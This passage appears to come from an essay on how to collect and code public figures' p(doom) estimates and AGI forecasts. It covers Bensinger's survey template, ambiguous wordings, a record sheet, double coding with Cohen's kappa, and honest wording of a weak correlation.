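A short horizon can also widen the gap between p(doom)s, but only by lowering some of them. Suppose two people both accept Lifland's 60 percent for an AGI that arrives soon. If one thinks AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving within ten years and the other thinks 1 percent, their ten-year p(doom)s are 48 percent and 0.6 percent. A late expected date can therefore bring a p(doom) close to zero, but it probably doesn't explain Yann LeCun's answer of below 0.01 percent. With Bengio's conditional 40 percent, that answer would require a chance of AGI below 0.025 percent, and LeCun has said that human-level AI might take only about a decade. An early date can't explain the highest figures by itself. If AGI is the only route to doom, a p(doom) above 90 percent requires a conditional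 figure above 90 percent, so Max Tegmark and Roman Yampolskiy must think that AGI would almost certainly end in disaster.

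## Collecting pairs that can be compared

Testing these explanations requires a conditional p(doom) and an AGI date that the same person gave at the same time. Compiled lists contain few such pairs, but a compiler can get more by asking everyone the same questions. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried this in December 2023. He posted an image listing about a dozen claims about AI and invited people to mark how likely they thought each one was and share the result. In *AI Views Snapshots*, Bensinger (2023) explained that arguments about AI risk on Twitter tended to be about which tribe someone belonged to, and that he wanted "more concrete claims, details, and probabilities".

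### Both answers on one template

Several of the claims concern "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Five of them bear on dates and danger:

- STEM+ AI will exist by 2035.
- STEM+ AI will exist by 2100.
- If someone builds STEM+ AI, AIs will be able to disempower humanity within ten years.
- If someone builds STEM+ AI, AIs will actually disempower humanity within ten years.
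- The first AI to reach that level will disempower humanity within three months.

The template avoids three faults of compiled lists. People fill it in all at once, so nobody has to match remarks that a person made months apart. Everyone's date is also for the same milestone, although it is a demanding one, and people who would count an AI that matches a good office worker as AGI might date AGI years earlier. Finally, the claims about disempowerment are conditional on STEM+ AI being built. Someone who doubts that it is coming can still say that it would be very dangerous, so an early date doesn't automatically raise the p(doom).

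Multiplying a person's probability for 2035 by their conditional probability of disempowerment still gives an unconditional figure, but this assumes that an early STEM+ AI is as dangerous as a late one, which Daniel Kokotajlo would dispute. The template has only one conditional figure for all arrival dates, so it can't show whether a person thinks delay would help.

It has no question asking for a median date either, but a compiler can rank people by the probability they give for 2035. A higher probability means an earlier expected arrival, so the sign flips, and a positive correlation would mean that people who expect STEM+ AI soon are more worried.

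The template also seems to ask which probabilities a "reasonable and informed" person could hold, separately from the respondent's own. Separate questions would have prevented the mistake compilers made when they recorded Holden Karnofsky's range of reasonable opinions as his own estimate. One respondent guessed that fewer than 1,000 people alive would qualify as "reasonable and informed".

### Who answered

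About ten people posted answers under the LessWrong version, and others replied on Twitter. Most shared an image, so a compiler has to read each mark off a picture. One person wrote out a chance of disempowerment below 1 percent, but for both dates deferred to the probabilities in someone else's forum post. This person later retracted the written answers in favor of an image. A compiler who copied the text would have a withdrawn estimate of disempowerment and no date to pair with it.

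Another commenter built a spreadsheet version, promised to collect answers from X and two forums, and later added a way to compare the recorded answers. Nobody seems to have published an analysis or an archived copy of the answers, and the live spreadsheet may no longer hold them. Until someone recovers the data, the snapshots show how to collect pairs, but we can't calculate the correlation from them. Anyone who recovers the data would need to check each row against the original picture, because some people may not have entered their own answers.

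Bensinger's earlier survey is a better example of how to keep the data. According to *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, it ran for 23 days and went to five named organizations, including OpenAI and DeepMind. The answers are available row by row, with respondents' comments. One respondent, who answered 68 and 63 percent, thought the first question didn't make clear whether it covered people who fail to apply safety research, and explained which reading they had used. Another answered 10 percent to both questions and admitted to "not thinking too hard about the difference between the two questions". Both comments are worth keeping beside the numbers. But the survey asked only about risk, so it has no AGI dates to pair with the answers.

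The template doesn't remove selection bias. People chose whether to fill in a snapshot, and many who did presumably followed Bensinger or read LessWrong. They could also see one another's answers, though Bensinger put his own behind a link and warned people not to look if they didn't want to be influenced. He had reason to be careful, since a comment on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* repeats his suggestion that respondents may have given higher figures because they knew he considered the risk high.

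### What one wording still left open

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, gave a pair of dates that another commenter read as a 99 percent chance that STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 and a 1 percent chance that it would exist by 2100. The commenter asked whether this was a contradiction. On the usual reading it is, because anything that exists by 2035 also exists by 2100.

Tang's reason, given in *All of Audrey Tang's Comments + Replies*, is that human scientists "will improve significantly" through better ways of combining what people want. When asked whether she meant they would improve enough to raise the bar for STEM+ AI, she said yes. So she took "by 2100" to mean "in 2100", and compared the AI with the scientists of that year instead of those alive in 2023. A compiler would place her among those who expect STEM+ AI soonest if ranking people by their answers for 2035, but last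 or nearly last if ranking them by their answers for 2100.

The misreading was found only because the template asks about both years. Two other pairs of claims allow the same kind of check. Nobody should give a higher probability that AIs will disempower humanity than that they will be able to, or a higher probability that they will do it within three months than within ten years. Compilers can look for such contradictions before they calculate anything, and ask the person what they meant.

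Differing interpretations of "disempower" caused more trouble, and no arithmetic check would catch them. One respondent asked whether a well-aligned AI taking over everything and creating a decent utopia would count as disempowerment. Another counted humanity as still in power if most governments went on collecting taxes and spending them on things like roads and hospitals, and at least half the world's energy went towards ends that specific humans wanted. The same person noted a stricter interpretation, in which people are in power only if they mainly use their abilities to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Under that interpretation, humanity has never been in power, so AI couldn't disempower it.

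Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of humans might disempower everyone else by using AI systems to seize power. The template's wording is that "AIs" will disempower humanity, which probably excludes such a coup, but a respondent could reasonably include it.

Adding more questions would settle some of this, but long questionnaires put people off. Dahlgren, in *The spectrum of views on AI safety*, argues for a small set of well-chosen estimates, somewhere between a bare p(doom) and an expert survey. For a paired list, three questions might be enough:

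1. By what year is it as likely as not that someone will have built an AI that does scientific research better than any scientist alive today?
2. If someone builds such an AI, how likely is it that AI causes the death of most humans within the following ten years?
3. Under the same condition, how likely is it that humans permanently lose the ability to overrule AI within those ten years, whether or not anyone dies?

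The phrases "will have built" and "alive today" rule out Tang's reading, and the last two questions separate outcomes that "disempower" combines. A compiler could send the questions to all 39 people in the encyclopedia table and publish the names of those who didn't reply. Keeping invited people separate from volunteers also helps. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* did this by putting its questions to a panel of 15 alignment researchers before opening them to forum readers.

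### A record sheet

Many well-known people won't answer a stranger's questions, so compilers will still need quotations. The sheet below, filled in with Tang's answers, has a line for each detail that lists tend to omit.

| Field | What to record | Tang's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact words | the full remark, with its hedges and the question | STEM+ AI "by the year 2035 but not by 2100"; AIs will be able to disempower humanity "but won't do it" |
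| Source | the person's own post, recording or transcript | comment on LessWrong under her own name |
| Date said | when the person spoke or wrote | the timestamp on her comment, not the date of Bensinger's post |
| Outcome | what the probability is about | AIs disempower humanity |
| Condition | anything the figure assumes | someone builds STEM+ AI |
| Horizon | the period covered and when it starts | ten years from when someone builds it |
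| AGI definition | the milestone being dated | better at research than the best scientists of the same year |
| Type of date | median, earliest year, range, or probability by a fixed year | probability by a fixed year |
| Later revisions | newer statements, without deleting the old one | check her January 2026 interview |
| Who asked | the interviewer or survey, and how they put the question | Bensinger, through a public template |

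The interview in the "later revisions" row is an episode of *Doom Debates*, in which Shapira (2026) introduced Tang as Taiwan's ambassador at large for cyberspace governance. A compiler should listen to it before presenting her 2023 answers as her current views.

"Who asked" should include any instructions the interviewer gave. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others, so any figures from those interviews would be closer to independent impressions than to all-things-considered views. The interviewer also said that the questions changed gradually between March 2023 and February 2024, so two people may have answered slightly different questions. A compiler should record which version each person heard.

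The coded number goes in a separate column from the exact words, so that someone who prefers another coding rule can recode the remark. If a person gives two figures in one interview, the list should include both, as Globaia does with a hollow marker for the second.

### Two people code every remark

Even careful compilers misread forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts on LessWrong, attached the date 2035 to a prediction by the research group Forethought. The compiler had taken Forethought to be predicting a century of progress in the decade after the prediction was made. A reader questioned the date because Forethought seemed to mean the decade after transformative AI arrives, whenever that might be. Most entries on most lists are never checked this way.

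In double coding, two people apply the same written rules to every remark without seeing each other's answers, and then compare them. Suppose two coders sort 40 p(doom) remarks into conditional and unconditional (the numbers are invented):

| | Second coder: conditional | Second coder: unconditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First coder: conditional | 6 | 4 |
| First coder: unconditional | 4 | 26 |

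They agree on 32 of the 40, or 80 percent. That sounds good, but most remarks are unconditional, so the coders would often agree by luck. Each called a quarter of the remarks conditional. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5 percent. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two coders, allows for this. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree every time:

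κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

So the coders got a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. At least one coder called 14 remarks conditional, and they agreed on only six of those. The rule is too unreliable to use as it is, perhaps because it doesn't cover remarks like Geoffrey Irving's, which can be read as either kind. The coders should discuss the eight disputed remarks, rewrite the rule and code all 40 again. They should still publish the first kappa, because agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of how clear the remarks were. If they can't settle some entries, they can calculate the correlation with each reading.

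For a paired list, whoever codes the AGI dates also shouldn't see the p(doom)s. Otherwise the coder may read a worried person's "within a decade or so" as an early date. The maker of the 2022 alignment chart ran the same risk with his guesses. Removing the names would help too, although the speaker of a quote like "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" is easy to recognize without a name.

### Wording the finding

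The summary of a carefully compiled list can still claim too much. Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research center that collects experts' predictions, calls its exercise a "canvassing" and reports that 386 experts answered at least one part and 251 of them answered an open-ended question in writing. But the summary in the center's *Being Human in 2035* (2025) begins "A majority of global technology experts say", which sounds like a finding about all such experts rather than those who replied.

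The 12 pairs behind the correlation of −0.23 could easily get the same treatment:

> AI experts who expect AGI soon are more likely to believe that it will destroy humanity.

This turns 12 people, one of whom founded a cryptocurrency platform and another of whom writes a blog, into "AI experts" in general. It also treats every p(doom) as a probability of extinction and hides how weak the pattern is. A sentence the data can support is longer and less exciting:

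Among 12 people who publicly gave both a p(doom) and an AGI date, in statements made no more than a year apart, those with earlier AGI dates tended slightly to give higher p(doom)s (rank correlation −0.23). Among the eight with the most precise dates, those with later dates tended slightly to give higher p(doom)s (+0.10).
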